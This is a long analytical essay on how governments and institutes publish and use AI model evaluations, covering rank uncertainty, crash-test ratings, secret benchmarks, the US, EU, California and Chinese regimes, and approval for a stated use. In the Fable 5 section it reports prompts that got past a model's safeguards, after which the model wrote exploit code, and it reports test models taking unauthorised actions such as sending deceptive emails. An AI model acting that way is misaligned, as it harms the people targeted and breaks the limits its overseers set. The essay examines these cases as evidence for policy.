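Those objections are sound, even though they came from companies with an interest in the matter. They count against ranking the companies, but they don't show that the state should have kept the reports private. A description of each takeover can help an official see which situations a company's cars can't yet handle. This diagnostic use works even if no two companies' totals are comparable.

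The department has since looked for a better measure. In April 2025 it issued draft regulations that would replace the takeover reports with reports of system failures that affect the car's driving. Companies would also have to report other events, such as cars getting stuck in the road. The new reports would be closer to what the public cares about, but journalists could still count them and rank the companies.

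### Why ranks are less certain than scores

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) had already described the problem with such lists in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, which examined comparisons of schools by exam results and hospitals by patient outcomes. They found that ranks are far less certain than the scores behind them. The uncertainty intervals of many institutions overlapped, so the data might separate the best from the worst but could not put the middle in order. They also warned that raw comparisons are unfair to schools whose pupils arrive with low marks and hospitals whose patients are sicker.

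Doing Business shows how a fairly precise score can give a very imprecise rank. Suppose a country's total had a standard error of 1 point on a 100-point scale. A 95% interval would run about 2 points either way. At seven places in the ranking per point, that is about 14 places either way, even before allowing for errors in the other countries' scores.

Intervals can also mislead people who compare them by eye. If two scores each have a standard error of *s* and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × *s*. By the usual 95% standard, the difference is real if it is larger than

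1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77s

But ordinary 95% intervals, which extend 1.96*s* either way, overlap until the scores are 3.92*s* apart, so a reader who treats any overlap as a tie will miss some real differences. In 1995, Goldstein and his colleague Michael Healy had suggested drawing narrower intervals of 1.39*s* either way, so that two of them just touch when the scores are 2.77*s* apart.

For example, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points, so the intervals overlap slightly. But if these are ordinary 95% margins and the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 40 points, which is smaller than V4's 51-point lead.

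Comparing every pair of models in a long list can show differences that don't exist. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and if all twelve were equally good, about three pairs would still appear to differ at the 95% confidence level.

### Crash-test stars

Car safety is the best-known case where public comparison seems to have improved the products. The US government began publishing crash-test results for new cars in the late 1970s and has rated cars from one to five stars since the 1994 model year. Euro NCAP, a European programme, published its first results in February 1997. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars under its rules, but Volvo's S40 did so that July.

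Better ratings also go with lower risk in real crashes. In a 1994 study of head-on collisions between two cars, Charles Kahane, a statistician at the US road-safety agency NHTSA, found that when both drivers wore seat belts and the cars weighed about the same, the driver of the car with good test results was 20–25% less likely to die than the driver of the one with poor results. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found in 2002 that cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. Comparing the two cars in the same crash largely removes the effect of differences in where and how people drive.

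This evidence shows that the tests measure something real. It is weaker evidence that publishing the results made cars safer, because governments were also tightening regulations and engineers were learning from each other at the same time. The speed of Volvo's success suggests that publication had some effect, but that is only one car, and Volvo already used safety to sell its cars.

Car manufacturers design for the tests used to rate them. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, took seven small SUVs with good ratings in a crash test of the driver's front corner and repeated the test on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then started rating the passenger's side too.

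Even there, the drivers got real protection. A car can do well in a crash test only if its structure holds up, whereas a language model can do well on leaked questions without having the ability they test. Stars also differ from ranks because every car can earn five, so a manufacturer gains by reaching the next standard but not by being slightly better than a rival. Once most cars have five stars, though, the ratings no longer help buyers choose between them, and NHTSA had to make its tests harder for the 2011 models.

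An AI institute that wants the benefits of crash-test ratings would need tests like crash tests, where the easiest way to get a better result is to make a better product. Some cyber tests may come close, since the model has to find its own way into a simulated network it hasn't seen before. But these tests measure a dangerous ability, and nobody wants developers to compete on that. Tests of whether a model resists misuse would be better candidates for star ratings, as long as they also penalise refusing harmless requests.

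### Bands and intervals

The simplest change an institute can make is to publish bands instead of exact scores. AILuminate's grades already do this, though most of them depend on a reference system that changes over time. B-READY sorts countries into fifths based entirely on how they compare with others, so a country can fall into a lower group even as its own score improves. Bands with fixed boundaries, like a star rating, avoid this problem and stop a company from advertising a lead of half a point.

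Publishing only bands hides the differences between models in the same band. Suppose that the top band for cyber skill starts at 80, and two models score 79 and 45. If officials publish only "below the top band" for both, outsiders can't see that one of them is close to needing restrictions. The model that scored 79 may even belong in the top band. If its true level is 82 and the standard error is 3 points, it had about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 80. As with any threshold, officials should fix the boundaries before testing begins. Publishing the underlying scores later would let others check that each model was in the right band.

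Intervals have smaller drawbacks, since they add information without removing any. They protect a developer from losing business over a difference that may be noise. But they usually cover random error only. CAISI's margin of 28 points for V4 excludes the effect of the choice of benchmarks, which mattered more. An institute can also make any two models look indistinguishable by testing them so little that the intervals are wide. It should say how large a difference its test could have detected. A finding of "no significant difference" is not reassuring if the test couldn't have detected a doubling in the success rate of attacks.

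### Separate scores and the reader's own weights

Publishing a score for each domain, with no total, protects users whose needs differ from the average. B-READY publishes its scores this way, but Rewmi's reporting shows how easily someone can average them anyway.

An institute could instead let readers choose the weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built such a tool from 135,634 votes that the Chatbot Arena site collected on 53 models between April and July 2025. They found that about 30% of the voters' prompts concerned software and AI, so the overall ranking largely reflects what programmers want.

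The order of the models changed little for many topics but a lot for others. The ranking for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for that topic. The model MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

The tool lets readers pick topics, give some of them double weight and see how the ranking changes. Jung and colleagues watched ten people who had experience with AI use the tool to choose a model. One, who was evaluating models for teaching mathematics, kept only high-school and early undergraduate topics. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate in one category because it was based on few votes. Several looked at individual prompts to see why a model had won. The group was too small and too experienced to show how the public would use the tool,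 and the study didn't test whether participants chose better models than they would have with an ordinary leaderboard.

Results for narrow topics are also noisier. Random error falls with the square root of the number of votes, so a topic with a fiftieth of the votes has about seven times the error of the full set. A reader who keeps narrowing the selection may end up choosing a model that leads only by chance.

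The larger problem is that nobody is answerable for the result. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. Companies will do so. In the earlier example, model A's developer could truthfully advertise first place with 70% of the weight on cyber, and model B's developer could do the same with equal weights. A regulator that has to justify a decision can't leave the weights to the reader. It could offer the tool to buyers and publish a fixed requirement for each ability for its own decisions. It could also report which comparisons hold under any weights, such as GPT-5.5's lead over V4.

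### Models without names

The UK institute tried a more drastic method in May 2024, when it published test results for five language models from major developers and identified the models only by colour. Several answered expert-written questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Two could complete short software tasks on their own but failed at longer ones. All five were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards.

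Hiding the names protects developers from bad publicity and probably makes them more willing to give a testing body early access when they are free to refuse. It also keeps attention on the state of the technology, which the institute most wanted to describe. The finding about safeguards lost little without the names because all five models failed, so everyone using a leading model at the time could assume that theirs was vulnerable.

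The finding about software tasks is different, because a company deciding which model to trust with its computers would want to know which two had succeeded, and couldn't find out. The public also couldn't check later whether the developer of a particular model had fixed its weaknesses. And a developer has less to fear from a bad result if it knows it won't be named.

Anonymity may not last, either. Each developer probably recognises its own model, which leaves one fewer to guess. As an institute publishes more domain scores, they become easier to match with scores that developers have already announced. By July 2026 the institute was naming models, as in its assessment of Kimi K3. That model's weights were about to become public, so defenders needed to know which model to prepare for.

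An institute could leave names out of its general reports on the field and still name any model that crosses a danger threshold fixed in advance. Developers would know the terms before handing over a model, but they might be less willing to hand one over if they expected it to cross the threshold.

### Secret questions and open procedures

B-READY protects its results from tampering by publishing all the data. AI testers can't simply copy this, because developers could train on the questions. Esposito and Zhang separate two things that people tend to call transparency: publishing the test items, and publishing how the institution works. Their model of a benchmark's validity over time is

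next year's validity = (1 − decay) × this year's validity + renewal

Decay is the share of its validity that a benchmark loses each year, and renewal is the validity that new questions add each year. If both stay constant, validity settles at renewal divided by decay. For example, if renewal is 0.2 a year, a benchmark that loses half its validity each year settles at 0.4, and one that loses a quarter settles at 0.8. Keeping questions secret slows the decay. In the model, open procedures and independence from developers raise renewal because they make the institution more accountable.

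Esposito and Zhang assume these effects rather than measure them, so their model can't show how much secrecy helps. It does explain why they reject both a fixed public benchmark, which quickly becomes less useful, and a private one that nobody supervises. The people who run a private benchmark can favour a company without falsifying anything, by choosing which abilities to include and when to retire a set of questions.

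The two therefore propose that an institution disclose who governs it, how it selects the people who write questions and how it checks for leaks. Organisations that claim to comply with a regulation based on a benchmark should also disclose how the benchmark's difficulty is distributed and when it was last updated, and none of these disclosures would help a model answer the questions.

Disclosures about governance don't let an outsider recalculate a score, though. They would not have revealed that staff changed China's rank by altering three entries in a data table. An institute that keeps its questions secret needs someone else to look for such changes. It could give a second institute full access to the questions and answers, and release old questions once it stops using them. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test and the raw results on the day of testing, so that anyone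 could check later that the released files hadn't been changed since. Staff could still alter the results before taking the fingerprint, so the second institute would have to rerun at least some of the tests itself.

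## How governments use evaluations of general-purpose models

The US government has gone further than keeping its test questions secret. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the score that brings a model under review is secret too. California, by contrast, makes large developers publish their own thresholds, and China prints pass marks in a national standard. Governments also differ in what they can do with a result:

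| Regime | Who tests | What a result triggers | Can the government block release? | What the public sees | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | National security agencies | A label and a request for early access | Not under the order | Nothing required | Diagnostic |
| US accord, September 2026 | Companies and their auditors | Repairs to the company's own controls | No | Nothing required | Diagnostic |
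| EU AI Act | Developers, and the AI Office if it chooses | Legal duties, and possibly restrictions | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | A list of models with systemic risk | Comparative, then diagnostic |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Safeguards the company has promised | No | The company's framework and a report on each model | Diagnostic |
| China's registration rules | Companies, then officials | Registration | Yes | A list of registered services | Diagnostic |

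### CAISI's agreements

American testing began with agreements made in August 2024, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would each give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every leading company or require anyone to tell the public about the tests. CAISI could tell a developer about a weakness and leave the developer to fix it, but the agreements gave it no power to stop a release.

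CAISI chose to publish some of its work, including its comparisons of Chinese and US models, but in August 2026 Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a small, struggling agency with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. The agency also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

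In October the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some critics fear the officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the agency more attention and money. Both could happen. A warning is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it, but outsiders have less reason to trust a published result if the testers answer to politicians. The World Bank's staff were in that position when they recalculated China's score.

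The agency has continued some technical work. In October its partner Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. The models answered correctly about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. A developer could use that finding to improve its safeguards without knowing how other models performed.

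### The classified benchmark

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also called Executive Order 14409, gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a process with three stages:

- **Benchmarking:** agencies build a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyber-attacks and similar tasks, and for setting a threshold.
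- **Designation:** the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and is a "covered frontier model".
- **Access:** the developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners.

The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or any other permission for releasing a model. It covers only cyber skills, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

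Developers can't decline the label, though they may decline to hand over a model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as objecting that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". He is right that the order provides no appeal. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without access from the developer, so a label before release will usually depend on the developer's cooperation. After release, the agency could test the model as any customer would.

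The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency makes the decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria.

Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, and hiding the threshold makes it harder for developers to keep a model's score just below it. But outsiders then can't check that officials set the threshold before they saw the score, a safeguard that the STREAM standard recommends for developers. The order directs officials to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not be able to check either.

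The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and their staff already work in secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement would add a second set of testers while keeping the questions secret, though the centres named already work for the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. The paper also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would reveal nothing about the test.

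### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August and presented it to leading companies at the White House, but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly through people familiar with the meeting, whose accounts Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

The framework reportedly covers models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but the last two terms have no clear definition. Companies are to submit models nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for the company's own employees.

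Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, so the limits on employees address a danger that a release test alone would miss. The secure environment also matters, because a model can affect people outside the test. In cyber evaluations in July, the UK institute gave two models internet access and switched off key safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails.

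If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best current model, the framework requires comparing a model with others before diagnosing it. A model could then go unreviewed because other models had improved, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

A bigger gap is that the framework leaves out open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which outperformed the previous best open-weight model in the British and American institutes' cyber tests. Including them might not have helped much, since the scheme is voluntary and a Chinese company has little reason to send its model to the NSA. But US developers of open-weight models might have taken part. Nolan reports that some of them fear customers will prefer closed models because they seem "government-approved", even though the framework offers no approval.

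The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it seems not to have been published since. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". Without the result or the standard, a customer can't tell from his statement whether Astra did well.

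### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the administration used export controls to force a released model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the Commerce Department banned access by foreign nationals, including those living in the US. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

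The evidence came from red-teaming by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and argues that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall.

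Anthropic defended itself mainly by comparing its model with others. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass had given attackers almost nothing new. The comparison is a good answer to the evidence in the report, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had the most to lose. It is less convincing on whether someone might extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. For that, Anthropic relied on testers' failure to find a general way around the safeguards in thousands of hours of trying.

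The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for the order. SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order* cites Axios reporting that officials had already tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. One official told Axios that the model would stay locked until the government's own security was stronger, which an evaluation of the model's safeguards can't measure.

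The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

In its letter, the department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its commitments, which include working with officials on how it releases future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commerce secretary said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

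The US government can block a model through export controls, but it had published no threshold for using them that way. The order that set up its process for reviewing models does include a threshold, but gives it no power to block one. After the June episode, developers may also feel less free to refuse a "voluntary" review, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the episode affects companies' willingness to comply.

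Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The current proposal scores four things: how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. This scale would give officials and companies a shared way to discuss the next case. But the first score depends on what existing tools can do, so it would fall whenever rival models improved, even if an attacker could do just as much damage with the bypass. The proposal also doesn't yet specify how severe a bypass should be before a government acts.

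### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. As quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, it describes four layers of protection for each company:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
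- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

An auditor under this accord checks whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", not whether the model is too dangerous to release. A company could pass the audit with weak controls that worked as it intended. The accord has companies fix any problems these checks find, but it sets no capability threshold.

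Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the accord by the standards of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the US. That committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord says the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and a government would find it hard to show that anyone had broken such a promise.

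The commitments have since become a little easier to check. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor on time, but they won't necessarily learn what the auditor finds.

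Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord supports turning these steps into law only "over time". The FRONTIER Act, a bill already in Congress that resembles the accord, would require risk management and independent evaluation and put a civilian body in charge of federal oversight.

### The European Union

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that has them counts as posing systemic risk. Read literally, this definition could exclude a model in 2026 with abilities that would have met it in 2024.

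Two other rules make the classification less dependent on the state of the field. The presumption based on 10^25 training operations stays fixed unless the Commission changes it. The Commission can also designate a model based on criteria that include benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and its number of business users. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, and low evaluation scores are an obvious way to support that argument.

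Once a model is classified, its developer must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't set a score at which the developer must stop. Companies that follow the code of practice set their own risk levels in advance and, before releasing a model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

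Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether a company complies when the company's documents are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not their scores.

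The code contains a second comparison, which can reduce the amount of testing. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model in respect of a particular risk. The reference must normally have been through the code's full risk assessment already, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The company must also know it well enough to judge it, which the code assumes for the company's own models. The new model has to meet three conditions:

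- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the two, for example in tools or safeguards, is likely to raise the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside experts to evaluate it for that risk. This saves effort on small updates. It resembles a rule-out test, because the company looks for easily gathered evidence that nothing has become worse.

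The margin of error strongly affects whether a new model qualifies as no more capable than a reference model. Suppose the two are equally capable and the company runs five benchmarks with independent errors. With no margin, the new model has a 50% chance of scoring no higher than the reference on each benchmark, but only a 3% chance of doing so on all five (0.5^5). A margin of two standard errors of the difference raises its chance of qualifying to 89%. But a model that is truly better by one standard error on every benchmark would then qualify 42% of the time, or 84% of the time if the company used only one benchmark. A regulator should therefore ask how many benchmarks a company used and how wide a margin it allowed.

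The code also lets companies ignore small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If each new model can become the reference for the next, those gains can accumulate. The AI Office could prevent this by asking companies to compare each model with the original reference as well as the latest one.

### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers publishing information about their evaluations. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and what they will do if a model crosses one. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

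State officials don't approve the model or set the thresholds, but a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the thresholds a company chooses become enforceable. This also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break. The penalty is small, too. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue per violation, whereas the EU's maximum would be at least 3%.

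*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Officials risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early, but waiting could leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence and report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois requires safety audits.

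Verification is the weak point because developers write their own summaries of the evidence. California's new rules for AI auditors, including the commission created by SB 813, may help. They could also be useful in Washington, because companies that signed the accord must find an independent auditor within weeks and the accord doesn't define who is qualified.

### China's pass marks

China comes closest to approving models by score. Before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company tests the service itself or hires a tester, and officials usually test it too. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results.

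The national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, gives the numbers. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge applications.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

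The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing by making its service refuse everything. AILuminate's grades are vulnerable to this tactic, but China's test shows that a safety standard can include a simple remedy.

The pass marks are fixed, so every service can pass. Random error affects only services near the boundary. With a sample of 1,000 answers, a service that truly gives acceptable answers 92% of the time would pass the first test more than 99% of the time, and one at 88% would pass only about 3% of the time. A service at 89% would have a 17% chance of passing. Three attempts with new samples would raise that to more than 40%, so a regulator needs to limit or at least record repeated attempts.

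A more serious problem is that a service can pass overall while failing every question about one kind of risk. The standard lists 31 kinds, from discrimination to content that threatens state security. Suppose one kind accounts for 10 of the 1,000 sampled questions. A service that failed all ten but answered 92% of the rest acceptably would still score about 91% and pass. Separate pass marks for the worst risks would prevent this, but they would need larger samples, because ten questions can't measure a failure rate precisely.

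These tests also measure what a service will say, much of it political, and reveal little about what the model could do for a skilled user. A service could pass all three even if its model could find flaws in banking software. China's system shows that a government can approve services by score on a large scale, but it offers little evidence that this would work for dangerous capabilities, where testers have to draw out a model's best performance instead of sampling its ordinary answers.

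### Compulsory approval or voluntary review

Supporters of voluntary review argue that governments learn more from willing companies. Anthropic, for example, has promised early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for their research. A law can require companies to give access, but it can't as easily get engineers to volunteer their concerns. Supporters add that voluntary review is easier to change when a test turns out to be poor, and that it doesn't delay every release to catch a few dangerous ones.

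The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways voluntary review can fail: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the danger. Compulsory approval would fully solve only the first problem. Officials could still choose bad criteria or run out of time, so a model that passed could still be dangerous. An agency with $10 million a year would struggle to examine every leading model thoroughly, and waiting for approval would burden developers.

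The choice depends partly on how much cooperation a compulsory scheme would lose. Roughly,

share of dangerous models stopped = share tested × detection rate × share of detected models held back

Suppose companies under voluntary review submit 80% of dangerous models, testers detect 90% of these, and companies hold back or fix 80% of those detected. The review then stops about 58% of dangerous models. Compulsory approval covers every model and can block every dangerous one detected, so it stops 90% if testers do equally well. If companies give only the minimum help and the detection rate falls to 50%, it stops 50%, slightly fewer than the voluntary scheme. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But compulsory approval would lose its advantage only if it made testing much less effective, and a regulator could penalise companies that obstruct testing.

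Critics of the US approach disagree about which way it errs. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Both have a point after Fable 5, because companies got neither the freedom of a voluntary system nor the protections of a proper licence, such as published criteria, written reasons and an appeal.

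Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A large developer can comply with such a process more easily than a small one, so Anthropic's support doesn't show that the burden would be light. A threshold based on capability would exempt most small developers, as long as officials published it.

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day it received the government's letter, and the EU's power to recall a model would work the same way for any closed model. Mistakes with closed models still do harm, but officials can limit it. A government that wanted to require approval for only some models could start with open-weight models above a fixed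 level of dangerous capability, which the US framework appears to leave out. It would still have no control over a foreign company that published the weights abroad.

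## Approval for a stated use

A government that can only allow or block a model has to weigh everything the model can do in a single decision. Regulators of medical products and vehicles usually decide only whether a product is good enough for a use its maker has described. This is bounded-use approval, meaning permission for a stated purpose, user group or setting.

### Intended use and equivalence

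The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges each medical device against its "intended use", such as holding a broken long bone together. By default a new type of device falls into the highest of three risk classes, and its maker has to prove independently that it is safe and effective. The maker can avoid this by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a suitable device already on the market, called the predicate. Guidance that the FDA issued in 2014 sets out the conditions:

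- The new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
- Its technology is the same, or differs in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.
- If the technology differs, the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The FDA calls this standard "comparative", but the comparison is within a fixed use, and the new device doesn't have to outperform the predicate.

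Manufacturers also can't claim equivalence by citing one product for the use and another for the technology. In the FDA's example, a company that wants to sell a knee implant with a new coating can compare it with a knee implant that has a different coating. A hip implant with the same coating can help show how to test the coating, but it can't be the predicate. If regulators applied this rule to AI, a company selling a diagnostic chatbot could not cite an existing diagnostic device for the use and a general office chatbot for the technology.

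Equivalence has weaknesses. Officials have to judge how broadly to define a use. The FDA, for example, treats repairing the middle of a bone and repairing its ends as the same intended use. A predicate can also be a device sold before the modern device law took effect in May 1976, so a chain of comparisons may begin with a product that never went through review.

### A tool for reading liver biopsies

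Drug regulators use a similar idea, "context of use", for tools that help companies produce evidence about a drug. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies it to AI. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), officials would judge a model's credibility "for a particular context of use".

One example is AIM-NASH, a tool from the Boston company PathAI that scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Researchers use the scores to decide which patients to enrol and whether a treatment has worked. The tool grades fat, inflammation and ballooning (swelling of damaged cells), and stages scarring from 0 to 4.

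In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted AIM-NASH in its first qualification opinion on an AI-based method, according to EMA's *Artificial intelligence tool reliably identifies disease severity and reduces variability*. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows a single central pathologist to use the tool in mid-stage and late-stage MASH trials, with slides from one named scanner, and requires the pathologist to accept or reject each score. PathAI's original wording already described an aid to pathologists, and the agreed wording added the scanner and the duty to accept or reject.

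The main study covered 1,501 cases from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists set the reference score for each case, with a third to break ties. The researchers measured how well other pathologists agreed with these scores, with and without the tool. They used weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that counts small disagreements less than large ones. PathAI had to show that agreement was at most 0.1 lower with the tool than without it.

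| Feature | With AIM-NASH | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The tool met the standard on all four features and improved agreement on two. It would have failed a fixed requirement of 0.6 on inflammation and ballooning, the features on which it helped most. But drug trials usually rely on several pathologists, often two readers with a third to break ties, and the EMA asked whether individual readers were the right comparison. PathAI then compared the tool's users with the combined scores of a panel. The users agreed with the reference slightly less than the panel did, but stayed within the 0.1 margin on all four features.

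The evidence is thinner for mild disease. Only 0.9% of the cases had no scarring. When separating the two mildest stages from the rest, pathologists agreed slightly less with the reference when they used the tool (0.497 with it, 0.539 without), and the interval for the difference extends to −0.129. The EMA accepted PathAI's reply that MASH trials mostly enrol sicker patients, but noted that it is less convincing for screening, where mild cases appear. An approval for reading liver biopsies in general would have covered many more patients with mild disease, for whom the evidence is weakest.

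PathAI separately tested the coloured overlays that mark features on a slide, and they narrowly missed their target for ballooning. The EMA accepted the result, partly because a pathologist also reads the slide. But this check may catch only large errors. In the main study, the procedure for rejecting a score applied to disagreements of two grades or more, which for ballooning means one score of 0 and another of 2.

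In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also accepted AIM-NASH, the first AI tool it had accepted for drug development. The FDA (2025) relied on studies in which pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. The agency holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation.

### Driving conditions

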